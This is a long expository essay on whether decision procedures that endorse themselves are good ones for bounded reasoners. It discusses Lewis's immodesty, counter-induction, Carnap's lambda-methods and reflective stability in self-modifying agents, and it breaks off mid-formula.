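# Whether Self-Endorsing Decision Procedures Are Practically Optimal for Bounded Reasoners

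## What does it mean for a decision procedure to endorse itself?

A decision procedure is a rule that takes a situation, together with what the reasoner knows about it, and returns a choice. Under expected utility theory, for example, the reasoner multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. "Do whatever worked last time" is another such rule. Which rule to use is also a choice, and a reasoner can make it with the rule she already has. A decision procedure endorses itself if a reasoner who uses it to compare the available procedures finds none better. David Lewis, in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), defined this property for methods of learning from experience and called it immodesty; later authors write of self-recommending or reflectively consistent procedures. The subject belongs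 to decision theory and the theory of knowledge, though economists have studied a similar property in constitutions, and AI researchers in machines that can rewrite their own code. The dispute is over whether a procedure that endorses itself is therefore a good one, especially for a reasoner with little time to think.

*Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, 2025) mentions an investor who has to leave instructions for her stockbroker without knowing what will be on offer. Her decision procedure is the rule by which she normally picks shares. The instructions are the successor, the procedure that will make the later decisions. (A successor can also be a rewritten version of the same agent, or a new agent that the first one builds.) She uses her rule to choose the instructions. If the best instructions by that rule amount to "do as I would do", the rule endorses itself.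 If they tell the broker to choose differently from how she would choose in his place, the rule is self-undermining.

The investor is also a bounded reasoner. She has limited time and memory, and she cannot work out every consequence of what she knows. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) gives an extreme example, a choice between two options where the right one depends on the digit of π at position 10^100. The digit follows from the definition of π, so under standard Bayesian decision theory the only way to choose is to calculate it first, which no realistic reasoner can do. Comparing decision procedures also takes computation, so working out which procedure is best may be as far beyond a bounded reasoner as working out the digit.

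Choosing a decision procedure is circular. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) credits the philosopher Brian Skyrms with observing that the choice is itself a decision problem, which requires a procedure to solve. Lewis compared this to shopping in a world where each consumer magazine ranks the consumer magazines. A shopper would have to know which magazine to believe before she could look up which one to believe.

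### The definition

Write E(P, Q) for the estimate of procedure Q's performance that a reasoner reaches by following procedure P. Then:

*P endorses itself if E(P, P) ≥ E(P, Q) for every rival Q.*

P "recommends" a procedure when a person or machine using P gives that procedure the highest estimate. P is self-undermining if some rival gets a higher estimate than P does.

Here, P still endorses itself if a rival ties with it, as in Lewis's original definition. His later note, *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, uses a stricter wording that requires a method's estimate of itself to be higher than its estimate of any rival. The difference matters for permissive rules. Pettigrew (2023) points out in *On choosing how to choose* that a theory on which every option is permissible permits its own use.

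For a method of forming beliefs, performance means accuracy. To compare decision theories, Pettigrew has the reasoner list the decision problems she might face and say how likely each one is. In each problem, and for each way the world might be, a theory's score is the utility of the option it picks. She then treats the theories themselves as options in one large decision problem and uses her own theory to choose among them. In *Lecture 4*, Pettigrew (2025) recasts this as a question about delegation: would you let someone who uses your theory choose on your behalf? His example is a £10 bet on a tennis match at a price not yet known, where every price is equally likely. A person who maximises expected utility and gives the player a one-in-three chance of winning will let someone with the same theory and credence decide for her. If she has the same credence but a certain aversion to risk,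 she will not delegate the decision, even to someone who shares both.

Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, stresses that Lewis's condition concerns only expected accuracy. Someone could meet it while suspecting that her way of forming beliefs is irrational, as long as she still expected it to get closer to the truth than the alternatives.

### Endorsing itself and being best

The following numbers are invented, and A, B and C are the only candidate procedures. Each of the first three rows gives the estimates a reasoner would reach by following one of the procedures, and the last row gives the scores the procedures would actually achieve.

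| | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates by A | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Estimates by B | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Estimates by C | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| True scores | 6 | 9 | 1 |

A and C endorse themselves, because each gives itself the highest number in its row, 6 for A and 8 for C. B does not endorse itself, because it gives A a 7 and itself a 5. But B is the best of the three, with a score of 9, compared with 6 for A and 1 for C. A reasoner who started with B and followed its recommendation would switch to A and do worse, while one who started with C would keep using the worst procedure.

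Whether a procedure endorses itself depends on a comparison within its own row, but whether it is best depends on the bottom row, and the definition doesn't require the two rows to agree. If every estimate were correct, all four rows would read 6, 9, 1, and only B would endorse itself, so the two properties coincide for a reasoner who cannot be wrong about performance. When some estimates are wrong, a procedure can have one property without the other, even if its estimate of its own score is correct. A's estimate of its own score is exactly right, but a user of A doesn't switch to B because A's estimate of B's score is wrong.

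The table also has two self-endorsing procedures that conflict with each other. In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky (2016) uses the title phrase for cases where self-modifying AIs could be built in different ways and each would preserve its original design. It is harder to say whether anything as bad as C could exist outside an invented table. The usual candidate is reverse induction, the rule of expecting the opposite of what past experience suggests.

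A and C can also be described as fixed points. A fixed point of an operation is something the operation maps to itself. Here the operation maps each procedure to the one it recommends, so A maps to A, B maps to A, and C maps to C. Someone who keeps following recommendations stops switching when she reaches a fixed point, and which one she reaches depends on the procedure she started with.

Societies that vote on their own voting rules face a similar question. Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a rule that requires *s* votes for change self-stable if, whatever the alternative rule, fewer than *s* voters prefer it. The existing rule need only avoid defeat, much as ties favour P in Lewis's definition. California's two-thirds requirement for school bond measures failed a similar test. A simple majority could change the requirement, and in 2000 voters lowered it to 55%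 through Proposition 39, which passed with 53.4%, too small a share to approve a bond under either the old rule or the new one. Barbera and Jackson say that their theory concerns which constitutions can last, not which are better.

### What the verdict depends on

The claim that a decision procedure endorses itself is incomplete unless we specify the rival procedures, the evidence, the measure of performance, and the problems the reasoner expects. Changing any of these can change whether the procedure endorses itself.

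The invented table shows that whether a procedure endorses itself can depend on which rivals are included. Removing A leaves B with estimates of 5 for itself and 4 for C. B now endorses itself, although neither B nor any estimate of B has changed.

For evidence, the clearest case is Lewis's own. He studied a family of methods due to Rudolf Carnap for estimating how common various kinds of thing are. Each method adds to the observed sample some number λ of imaginary observations, spread evenly over the kinds, and reads off the frequencies; a larger λ means more caution in learning from experience. Lewis measured accuracy by squared error and worked out which value, λ′, a given method recommends:

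λ′ = (1 − q) / (q − 1/k)

Here k is the number of kinds and q is the method's estimate of the sum of their squared frequencies, which is 1 if everything belongs to a single kind and 1/k if the kinds are equally common. The self-endorsing methods are the fixed points, where λ′ = λ. Lewis proved that there is always exactly one, and that which one it is depends on the sample. If everything observed so far is of one kind, the method with λ = 0 endorses itself, because it uses the sample frequencies as its estimates, so q = 1 and the formula gives λ′ = 0. If the sample is mixed, the self-endorsing method has a positive λ. Lewis was not pleased that the λ = 0 method can endorse itself, because after a single observation it yields complete certainty that the next thing will be of the same kind.

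He preferred to blame the measure of accuracy, and a simple case from Christensen shows how much the choice of measure matters. You have excellent evidence that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, so your credence in heads is 0.6. Suppose inaccuracy is the distance between a credence and the truth, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Then your expected inaccuracy is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, but certainty of heads has an expected inaccuracy of 0.4, so by this measure your credence undermines itself. If you instead square the distances, as the widely used Brier score does, your credence has an expected inaccuracy of 0.24, certainty still has 0.4, and no other credence has a lower expected inaccuracy than yours. It seems wrong to conclude from the first calculation that a credence of 0.6 was unreasonable.

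Whether a rule endorses itself depends just as much on the problems the reasoner expects to face. Pettigrew and colleagues show this with a choice between Safe, which pays £1 million for certain, and Risky, which has a 10 in 11 chance of paying £5 million and otherwise pays nothing. Suppose that the investor's rule picks Risky, that her broker has an 11% chance of facing this choice, and that she receives £1 million if he does not face it. Instructing him to take Safe then guarantees her £1 million. Instructing him to take Risky gives her an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people prefer the guarantee, and if her rule does too, it undermines itself, because it picks Risky when she faces the choice but recommends Safe for the broker. Suppose instead that she receives nothing if the broker does not face the choice. Safe then gives her an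 11% chance of £1 million, and Risky a 10% chance of £5 million. Most people prefer Risky here, and if her rule does too, it endorses itself. Expected utility theory, in the version due to the statistician Leonard Savage, avoids such reversals. It picks the option with the highest expected utility in every problem, so by its own estimates no other rule can do better on average, however likely the various problems are.

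### Consistency and stability

The phrase "endorses itself" often blurs two properties that writers on self-modifying machines separate. An agent is reflectively consistent if it can approve a successor of its own kind. It is reflectively stable in some respect if it approves only successors that are like it in that respect. *Reflective stability*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, illustrates the difference with a satisficer, an agent content with any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 9, and the satisficer expects 9.2 from another satisficer and 9.8 from a maximiser, an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected utility, it will approve either (the figures are invented). The satisficer is therefore reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, since its successor may not be a satisficer.

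This satisficer does not endorse itself by Lewis's definition either, because its estimate for the maximiser is higher than for its own kind. It does not require an option to have the highest estimate. Pettigrew's more lenient wording requires only that a theory count itself among the permissible options, so a satisficer could meet it. The two standards agree for a procedure that always requires the best option.

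Even the satisficer's consistency depends on the problems it will face. The blog post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that turning into a maximiser is often the easiest way for a satisficer to reach its target. One reader gave an example where it is the only way. Sally, a satisficer whose target is 9 paperclips, is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and then 10 if she turns down the 9. As a satisficer she will accept the 9, so her expected total is 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for the 10, and her expected total would be 9. She can therefore endorse becoming a maximiser but not remaining a satisficer. Another reader replied that an agent that chose whole strategies, instead of one move at a time, could hold out for the 10 without rewriting itself.

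Reflective stability applies to particular features of an agent. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) defines a property of an AI system as reflectively stable if a system that can modify itself keeps it. An agent that cares only about paperclips will ordinarily build only successors that care about paperclips, so its goal is stable. Sally's goal also survives her conversion, but her satisficing does not. Arbital's entry warns against reading "stable" as "good", and the paperclip agent illustrates why.

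### Three claims about what self-endorsement is worth

The first claim is that self-endorsement is necessary, meaning that no self-undermining procedure is a good one. Lewis and Pettigrew both hold this, and *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) includes a version of it: "we would expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use." The claim depends heavily on what "good" means. If it meant having the highest true score, procedure B would be a counterexample. Lewis had in mind whether a method deserves trust, and Pettigrew whether a theory gives the correct account of rational choice for an ideal agent, one that can always do what the theory requires.

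The second claim is that self-endorsement is sufficient for a procedure to be good. Lewis and Pettigrew both reject this. A more guarded version would add conditions, for instance that the rivals include every procedure the reasoner could run, or that the estimates respect the evidence.

The third is a claim about practice and allows exceptions. Among the procedures that a bounded reasoner is likely to consider, those that endorse themselves are more often practically optimal than those that do not. "Practically optimal" means performing about as well as any procedure the reasoner could actually run, on the tasks it will actually face. (Computer scientists have a stricter relative of this idea, bounded optimality, for programs on a given machine.)

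These claims are not independent. If the first held without exception for practically optimal procedures, the probability that a self-endorsing candidate is good would equal the share of good candidates divided by the share that endorse themselves. The third claim would then follow as long as some candidates failed the test, but the test might still be nearly useless. If one candidate in ten is good and nine in ten endorse themselves, learning that a candidate endorses itself raises its chance of being good from 10% to about 11%. If only two in ten endorse themselves, the chance rises to 50%. Lewis made the same point when he wrote that the value of his condition depends on how selective it is.

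## Can a procedure that keeps failing endorse itself?

A gambler who bets on red because black has come up six times in a row is using reverse induction, at least about roulette. Counter-induction, as philosophers usually call it, is the standard counterexample to the claim that a procedure must be good if it endorses itself. In 2008 Yudkowsky retold it as a joke about creatures who reason this way. When asked why they stick to a method that has never worked, they cite its record of failure as their reason.

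### Two rules and their records

In a hypothetical valley where every day is either wet or dry, the crudest form of induction predicts that tomorrow will be like today, and reverse induction predicts that it will be unlike today. Forecasters call the first rule persistence forecasting. In *Tracking Track Records*, Lipton (2000) reports hearing from a meteorologist on a hiking trip that it still compared well with more sophisticated techniques.

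Suppose the weather has carried over from one day to the next 90 times out of 100, so induction has been right 90 times and reverse induction 10 times. A reasoner uses these records to pick a rule for tomorrow's forecast. If she reads them inductively, she expects each rule to keep succeeding at its past rate, so she gives induction a 90% chance of success and reverse induction 10%. If she reads them by reverse induction, she takes each rule's chance of success to be one minus its past success rate, which gives reverse induction 1 − 0.10 = 90% and induction 1 − 0.90 = 10%. Either way, she gives the higher chance to the rule she used to read the records, so both rules endorse themselves.

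In a valley where the weather has switched 90 times out of 100, the records swap, and so do the recommendations.

| | Steady valley | Changeable valley |
|---|---|---|
| Past record of induction | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Past record of reverse induction | 10 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Inductive estimate for induction | 90% | 10% |
| Inductive estimate for reverse induction | 10% | 90% |
| Reverse-inductive estimate for induction | 10% | 90% |
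| Reverse-inductive estimate for reverse induction | 90% | 10% |

In the changeable valley, each rule recommends the other, so neither is a fixed point. A reasoner who followed every recommendation would alternate between them. If she switched after each forecast, she would be right about half the time, even though one of the rules is right 90% of the time.

The pattern holds for any success rate. If induction has been right a fraction *p* of the time, reverse induction has been right 1 − *p* of the time. A user of either rule then estimates *p* for her own rule and 1 − *p* for the other. Both rules therefore endorse themselves when *p* is above one half, which is when induction has mostly succeeded and reverse induction has mostly failed. Both undermine themselves when *p* is below one half. Someone who learned only that a rule had endorsed itself could infer that the weather had mostly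 been steady, but not which of the two rules it was.

More caution about small samples does not stop a failing procedure from endorsing itself. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so 90 successes in 100 trials give an estimated chance of success of 91/102, or about 89%. The reverse version swaps the successes and failures before applying the same rule, so reverse induction's 10 successes and 90 failures also give 91/102.

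Logic alone doesn't favour the steady valley either. If every possible sequence of wet and dry days is equally likely, both rules will be right half the time on average. *The Problem of Induction* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the No-Free-Lunch theorems, which extend this result to every learning algorithm.

### Black's argument and its twin

The example grew out of an attempt to defend ordinary induction. Most people think that induction's past success is a reason to trust it. David Hume objected in the eighteenth century that this is circular, because only someone who already reasons inductively will treat past success as a sign of future success. Max Black, in *Problems of Analysis* (1954), still thought that an inductive rule could support itself. His rule says that if most of the A's examined in varied conditions have been B, the next A will probably be B too.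 He then applied the rule to its own record. It had led from true premises to a true conclusion in most of the varied cases examined, so it would probably do so next time. Black pointed out that repeated failures would have counted against the rule, and he inferred that repeated successes must count in its favour.

Wesley Salmon (1957), in *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?*, answered Black with a parallel argument for the opposite rule. This rule says that if most of the A's examined have not been B, the next A probably will be. Someone who has met mostly dark-eyed Italians would use it to predict that the next one will have light eyes. The rule has usually failed, so, applied to itself, it implies that it will probably succeed next time. The two arguments start from the same facts, because the opposite rule fails in just the cases where Black's rule succeeds. Neither argument would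 help someone who seriously wondered which rule was better.

Salmon argues that treating the record as evidence for the conclusion is itself circular. A person who distrusted Black's rule might take its long run of successes as a sign that it was due to fail. She would have to accept the rule already to count those successes in its favor.

Black replied that we have independent grounds for rejecting the twin. Salmon, in *The Problem of Induction*, agreed, but asked what we would have said if nobody had noticed those grounds, and whether ordinary induction might have faults that nobody has noticed yet. Black thought self-supporting arguments could strengthen our confidence in a rule that we already knew to be fairly good, but he did not offer them as an answer to Hume. The twin does not refute his view, but it does mean that our initial confidence in the rule has to come from something other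 than a self-supporting argument.

According to Salmon, Peter Achinstein found neither the twin nor Black's answer to it sufficient, and in 1962 made a further attempt to show that the argument was circular. Black responded that December, and Achinstein's *Circularity and Induction* (1963) again argued that anyone who supports an inductive rule by citing its past success is arguing in a circle. *'Self-Supporting' Inductive Arguments* (1970) described Black as one of the leaders of a movement that accepted what others considered a circular argument.

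### What the example takes for granted

Brian Skyrms's *Choice and Chance* (1966) addresses the circularity by sorting arguments into levels. Arguments about the weather belong to level 1, arguments about how well level-1 arguments work belong to level 2, and so on. The support for the rule at each level comes from the level above, so no rule has to support itself. But Skyrms saw that a reverse inductor can support her rules in the same way. Her level-1 forecasts have mostly failed, so at level 2 she expects the next ones to succeed. If that expectation fails too, at level 3 she expects it to succeed next time.

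She can keep endorsing reverse induction only if she uses it at every level. In the steady valley, someone who applies reverse induction to the weather but ordinary induction to methods will see that reverse induction succeeds 10% of the time and give it up. The gambler at the roulette table probably mixes the two as well, since he expects the casino to be where it was yesterday. Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, denies that any universal rules of induction exist. If Norton is right, nobody uses one rule at every level, and neither induction nor reverse induction can endorse itself in the way the table shows.

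The table also omits an obvious hypothesis for anyone living in the changeable valley, which is that the weather there usually changes. An inductive reasoner who considers it has 90 favourable cases out of 100, so she predicts a change. She now makes the same forecasts as the reverse inductor, but by ordinary induction. Hans Reichenbach defended induction on this basis. As Salmon explains it, if some rival method kept succeeding, its success would be a regularity that induction could discover. Later proofs about following whichever method has the best record make the idea precise. An inductive reasoner with a memory and a few more hypotheses therefore does well in the changeable valley, and only the crude rule of persistence undermines itself there.

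How far ahead the reasoner looks also matters. Black had argued that reverse induction corrects itself just as ordinary induction does, since both revise their estimates as new cases come in. Salmon showed that if the frequency of an event settles down to a limit, ordinary induction eventually gets as close to that limit as anyone likes, while reverse induction settles on one minus the limit. If the event happens 90% of the time, reverse induction's estimates settle at 10%, which is 80 percentage points too low. They settle on the right answer only if the limit is exactly one half.

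Salmon's proof is mathematics, so a reverse inductor can accept it, and it causes trouble for her own plans. Suppose that in the steady valley she has to choose a successor for the next 1,000 days instead of for tomorrow. Each possible successor will keep records for both rules, whichever one it is using. Predictions of change have been right 10% of the time so far, so she expects them to be right 90% of the time from now on. After another 100 days, she expects their record to be 100 out of 200. From then on it will be better than even, so a successor that reasons as she does will distrust them and switch to predicting persistence, which she now expects to be right only 10% of the time. She should therefore expect this successor to be right on 90 of the first 100 days and 90 of the other 900, or 180 in all.

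A successor that uses ordinary induction would begin by predicting persistence and get 10 of the first 100 days right. It would then notice the shift, start predicting change, and get 810 of the other 900 right, for a total of 820. So by her own estimates she should hand over to an inductive reasoner. The two successors would have the same number of correct predictions after 200 days, and she prefers a successor like herself only over shorter periods. An inductive reasoner in the same valley can endorse a successor like herself, because she expects predictions of persistence to remain right 90% of the time and expects that successor to keep making them.

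Reverse induction is therefore a much weaker counterexample for a reasoner who can think through what her successors will do. It remains just as strong for a reasoner who only asks which rule will do better tomorrow. She will get the same answer every day and keep a rule that is wrong nine times out of ten. A bounded reasoner may well be in this position, because she may lack the time or computing power to look further ahead.

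### Whether reverse induction is coherent

"One minus the observed frequency" works as an estimate only when there are two possible outcomes. With *k* outcomes, the estimates add up to *k* − 1 instead of 1. If 60% of days have been dry, 30% wet and 10% snowy, the rule gives 40% for dry, 70% for wet and 90% for snow, a total of 200%. Salmon already knew that Black's counter-inductive method led to contradiction. But consistent methods of the same general character exist, and Salmon mentions one that Arthur Burks had described under the name "diamond-method".

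A simple repair is to divide by *k* − 1:

estimate for an outcome = (1 − its observed frequency) / (*k* − 1)

The estimates become 20% for dry, 35% for wet and 45% for snow, which add up to 100%. With two outcomes the formula gives the same answers as before, so the valley example is still correct.

The repaired rule is also flawed, because its estimates depend on how the reasoner divides up the outcomes. If she counts wet and snowy days as a single kind, there are only two kinds, and her estimate for a dry day jumps from 20% to 40%. Laplace's rule also gives slightly different answers for different divisions, but the difference shrinks as evidence comes in, whereas in reverse induction it does not.

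The repaired rule can also contradict itself when the reasoner applies it both to the weather and to her own predictions. Suppose she always predicts snow, which she considers the most likely outcome, and has been right on 10% of days. A prediction is either right or wrong, so with these two outcomes her rule gives her next prediction a 90% chance of success. But the prediction will succeed only if it snows, and she has already put the chance of snow at 45%. To avoid the contradiction, she would have to choose one way of dividing up the outcomes and use it for every question, including questions about her own record.

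Another way to test for coherence is to ask whether a Bayesian could reason like this. A Bayesian starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses before the evidence comes in, and revises it by the rules of probability. Yudkowsky gives an example of a Bayesian who could. She sees nine balls drawn from an urn, three red and six white. If she thought beforehand that every proportion of red balls was equally likely, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. But if she was certain that the urn started with ten balls of each colour, and nobody puts the drawn balls back, seven of the remaining eleven are red and the chance is 7/11. With this second prior, she is consistent in expecting red more as she sees more white balls.

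Her reverse induction cannot last, however. The urn runs out after 20 draws, and an eleventh white ball would refute her. She also cannot coherently extend it to an endless sequence if she thinks the order of the results doesn't matter. Bruno de Finetti's theorem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, implies that she must then reason as if each ball were an independent draw with some fixed but unknown chance of being white. Each white ball makes high values of that chance more probable relative to low ones, so it can never lower her probability that the next ball is white.

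Preferring complex hypotheses to simple ones, the reverse of Occam's razor, has a similar limit. Suppose there are infinitely many hypotheses, but only finitely many at each level of complexity. Give one of them a probability of one in a million, and suppose every more complex hypothesis gets at least as much. There are infinitely many of those, and any million and one of them have a total probability above 1, which is impossible. So no prior can favour complexity indefinitely, and the probabilities must eventually start falling towards zero.

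This rules out less than it seems to. A prior can rise with complexity through the first trillion hypotheses before it begins to fall. The argument would also work for a list in any other order, so it gives simplicity no special support. A bounded reasoner also considers only a finite number of hypotheses. With four, she can give 10% to the simplest and 20%, 30% and 40% to the others in order of increasing complexity, without breaking any rule of probability.

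### Cheaper ways to pass

Reverse induction at least depends on the evidence, and in the changeable valley it fails its own test. Other procedures endorse themselves whatever happens. Salmon imagines a crystal gazer who is asked whether his method predicts well. He looks into the ball and reports that crystal gazing will do very well in future and that the scientific method will have a run of bad luck. If anyone objects, he can reply that scientists also judge their method by using it.

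Lipton calls this self-certification and distinguishes it from honestly examining a track record. Suppose someone trusts an instrument because it has always been accurate, but she thinks it was accurate only because she trusted its readings. She has never checked it against anything else, so she would believe the same thing if it were broken. The same is true of the crystal gazer and his ball. In the valley, by contrast, both reasoners could see whether it rained.

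Salmon also gives an example from deductive logic. Affirming the consequent is the fallacy of arguing from "if P then Q" and Q to P. The premises "if affirming the consequent is valid, then coal is black" and "coal is black" are both true, on the usual logical reading of "if". From them, we can use affirming the consequent to infer that affirming the consequent is valid.

A computer program can pass even more easily if its routine for choosing a successor is a single instruction to copy the program. The program is then a fixed point, but Lewis's definition does not apply as it stands because the program makes no estimates. A programmer could fix that by adding a line of code that scores the program at 100 and everything else at 0.

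The theory that permits every option therefore permits its own use, as Pettigrew observed, but it also permits switching to reverse induction or to the crystal ball. Because it rates all procedures equally, it endorses itself if ties are allowed but fails under Lewis's stricter wording. The self-copying program with its extra line passes both versions of the test.

That extra line would work for any procedure. For example, a rule for betting on horses might always back the one with the longest name. If we add a clause that ranks this rule first whenever its user compares rules, the rule endorses itself and the bets stay the same. Every way of making ordinary choices therefore has a self-endorsing version, so the test rules out none of them unless we restrict how procedures may evaluate each other. Exactly one method passed Lewis's test for each sample, but he was comparing methods within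 one narrow family.

An obvious restriction is that a procedure must be able to fail its own test. This excludes the crystal gazer, the self-copying program and the theory that permits everything, but not reverse induction.

### What a circular argument can still do

Many defenders of Black's kind of argument rely on a distinction that Richard Braithwaite drew in 1953. As *The Problem of Induction* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is one of its premises, and rule-circular if it uses a rule to conclude that the same rule is reliable. Black's argument is only rule-circular, and so is any argument for our most basic ways of reasoning. Frank Ramsey noted that we can only examine the reliability of memory by using memory, since whoever runs the experiment has to remember the result. Lewis Carroll made a similar point about logic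 with a story in which a tortoise accepts P, and accepts that P implies Q, but will not conclude Q no matter how many further premises Achilles gives him.

Salmon thought that both kinds of circular argument beg the question. James Van Cleve and others disagree about rule-circularity. They think a person can gain a justified belief by using a reliable rule, even if she hasn't shown that it is reliable. On this view, the inductive reasoner in the steady valley has a justified belief in her rule and the reverse inductor does not, although their arguments have the same form. This may be right as an account of justification, but the two reasoners differ only because the inductive reasoner's rule is reliable, since both rules endorse themselves.

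The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a "Fair-Treatment Principle", by which we should trust a way of reasoning until we have a specific reason to doubt it. We have plenty of reasons to doubt reverse induction, above all that it usually leads to false conclusions. Those failures are a good reason for us, but a reverse inductor would count them as evidence for the method. David Papineau concedes this in a remark quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saying that the inductive argument for induction is "not supposed to do very much". The argument is a consistency check for people who already reason inductively.

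Lipton thinks the check is worth more than that. He holds that a strong inference is roughly one you would not have made if its conclusion had been false. If induction were unreliable, we would have seen it fail and stopped trusting it, so our trust is sensitive to the facts. The reverse inductor's trust is sensitive in the wrong direction, because she accepts her rule in the steady valley, where it fails, and rejects it in the changeable one, where it works. This seems to me the best account of the difference between the two reasoners, but to apply it we need to know which valley we are in, and we learn that by ordinary induction. Lipton accepts that the argument will not persuade a sceptic.

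Yudkowsky would set the sceptic aside and have a person examine her reasoning with all the reasoning ability she currently has, because she has nothing else to use. He thinks her aim should be to find and fix mistakes. He was thinking of an AI considering a change to the part of its own code that performs induction. He argues that a designer who would not want the AI to delete that part should not hold that induction is unjustifiable.

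He does not treat self-endorsement as a mark of quality, because an imaginary map and four copies of it will agree with each other just as five accurate maps of a city will. He also accepts that most minds, if generated at random and left to settle into agreement with themselves, would probably be wrong. He thinks better of human minds because they were shaped by natural selection, which would quickly have removed animals that expected the opposite of what they had experienced.

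Evolutionary history provides evidence about how well a procedure works, independent of the procedure's rating of itself, and it covers some subjects better than others. Yudkowsky notes that evolution fitted our brains for life on the savanna, not for mathematics. A reverse inductor, who expects past patterns to reverse, would read the same history as a sign that induction was about to stop working. Yudkowsky advises against being born with a stupid prior, but he has no argument that would change her mind.

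## Should a procedure that recommends a rival be rejected?

Reverse induction and the crystal ball endorse themselves but are still bad methods. Lewis accepted that passing the test of self-endorsement proves little, but he thought that failing it was serious. If someone trusts a method of forming beliefs, and that method rates a rival as more accurate, her trust is a reason to switch to the rival. If the second method also recommends a rival, she should switch again, and she can stop only at a method that endorses itself. Lewis therefore called self-endorsement a necessary condition for stable trust. In his comparison with consumer magazines, *Consumer Bulletin* rates *Consumer Reports* a best buy and itself not acceptable, so a reader could not go on trusting the *Bulletin* completely.

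She could still trust the *Bulletin* to some extent. If it is right about the two magazines, she has something better to read. If it is wrong, its mistake is about magazines, and it may still be the best guide to washing machines. A self-undermining procedure can be the best available, but only if it is wrong about how the procedures compare. Procedure B in the earlier table of invented scores is an example, since its users would have done worse by taking its advice.

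Lewis also claimed that any self-endorsing method deserves more trust than any self-undermining one. Taken literally, this puts the crystal gazer ahead of a careful forecaster who thinks a colleague's method is slightly better than her own. Lewis's closing summary applies the condition only to methods that are "otherwise adequate", which excludes the crystal gazer. But then we need another way to tell which methods are adequate before we can apply the condition.

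### Following the advice of Carnap's methods

Lewis tried out the condition on Carnap's λ-methods. Suppose a reasoner has examined *s* things, of which *s*ᵢ belong to kind *i*, and there are *k* kinds. The probability that the next thing belongs to kind *i* is then:

(*s*ᵢ + λ/*k*) / (*s* + λ)

With two kinds and λ = 2, this is Laplace's rule of succession. After drawing one red ball from an urn of red and white balls, someone using Laplace's rule gives the next ball a 2/3 chance of being red. Someone using λ = 0 is certain it will be red, and someone using λ = 1,000 puts the chance just above one half.

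To measure accuracy, Lewis borrowed a formula from Carnap. Imagine drawing every possible sample of some fixed size *t* from the population, using each one to estimate how common the various kinds are, and averaging the squared errors. If *R* is the sum of the squared true frequencies, the average is approximately:

[*t*(1 − *R*) + λ²(*R* − 1/*k*)] / [*k*(*t* + λ)²]

The first term in the numerator comes from chance differences between samples, and a large λ reduces their effect. The second comes from the imaginary observations, which pull every estimate towards equal frequencies and add error if the population is lopsided. The best value is λ = (1 − *R*)/(*R* − 1/*k*), whatever *t* is. A user of a λ-method doesn't know *R*, so she substitutes her own estimate, which gives the earlier formula for λ′.

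For example, suppose she has drawn ten balls from a very large urn, eight red and two white, and she uses Laplace's rule. Her estimate of *R* is about 0.654, so she gets λ′ = 2.25. Repeating the calculation with each new value gives 2.36, then 2.42, approaching 2.46, the only value that recommends itself on this sample. With that value, the next ball has a 74% chance of being red, compared with 75% under Laplace's rule. By her own original estimate, raising λ from 2 to 2.25 would reduce her average squared error by about 0.2% for samples of ten. Laplace's rule fails Lewis's test here, but she has almost no reason to give it up.

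In other cases the small steps lead somewhere absurd. Suppose the urn holds 1,000 balls and she has drawn only one, which was red. Lewis's equations then reduce to:

λ′ = 999λ / (1,000 + λ)

If she starts with Laplace's rule, it recommends λ′ = 1.994, which raises her credence that the next ball is red from 66.67% to 66.70%. This change is harmless, but every positive λ recommends a slightly smaller one, and only 0 recommends itself. If she followed these recommendations about 2,000 times without drawing another ball, her λ would fall to 0.1 and her credence in red would rise to 95%. Each step is an improvement by the estimate she makes just before taking it, but together the steps move her toward certainty that every ball is red.

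The same equation holds if she has drawn no balls. The self-endorsing method is again λ = 0, and its user is certain that all the balls are the same colour, although she has no idea which.

Lewis thought nothing could be a clearer case of unreason than λ = 0. But if only self-endorsing λ-methods are acceptable, and λ = 0 is unacceptable, then a person with one observation has no acceptable method. He considered this worse than ordinary scepticism, which is only the view that we have no good reason to adopt any particular method. He kept the self-endorsement condition and suggested looking for other methods or, preferably, another measure of accuracy. He therefore gave more weight to his judgement that λ = 0 is unreasonable than to the result of the test.

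### One method passes, or all of them do

Spielman (1972), in *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models*, argued that Lewis had made a conceptual error in setting up his equations. The woman with eight red balls and two white ones knows which sample she drew, but Carnap's measure also counts errors her method would make on samples she did not draw. Spielman proposed that an estimate of accuracy should ignore circumstances that the evidence rules out. He proved that every admissible λ-method endorses itself under this rule, and concluded that Lewis's criterion was "of no value".

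In his reply, *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, Lewis credited Spielman with the proof but described the change as a remedy for the trouble with λ = 0. He still thought stable trust required self-endorsement. He had considered a similar change in 1971, asking why anyone should care about errors in cases she knows cannot arise. His version averaged only over samples that included the actual evidence, and it didn't help a person with no evidence, for whom λ = 0 was still the only self-endorsing method.

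After one red ball, certainty passes the test under both Carnap's measure and Spielman's version, so neither result helps a reasoner who wants to avoid jumping to conclusions. Laplace's rule fails under Carnap's measure but passes under Spielman's version.

The coin that lands heads 60% of the time, described earlier, shows why the measure has so much influence. Suppose a person has a credence of *p* in heads and considers replacing it with *x*. The inaccuracy she expects from *x* is:

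- with squared error, *p*(1 − *p*) + (*x* − *p*)²
- with absolute error, *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*x*

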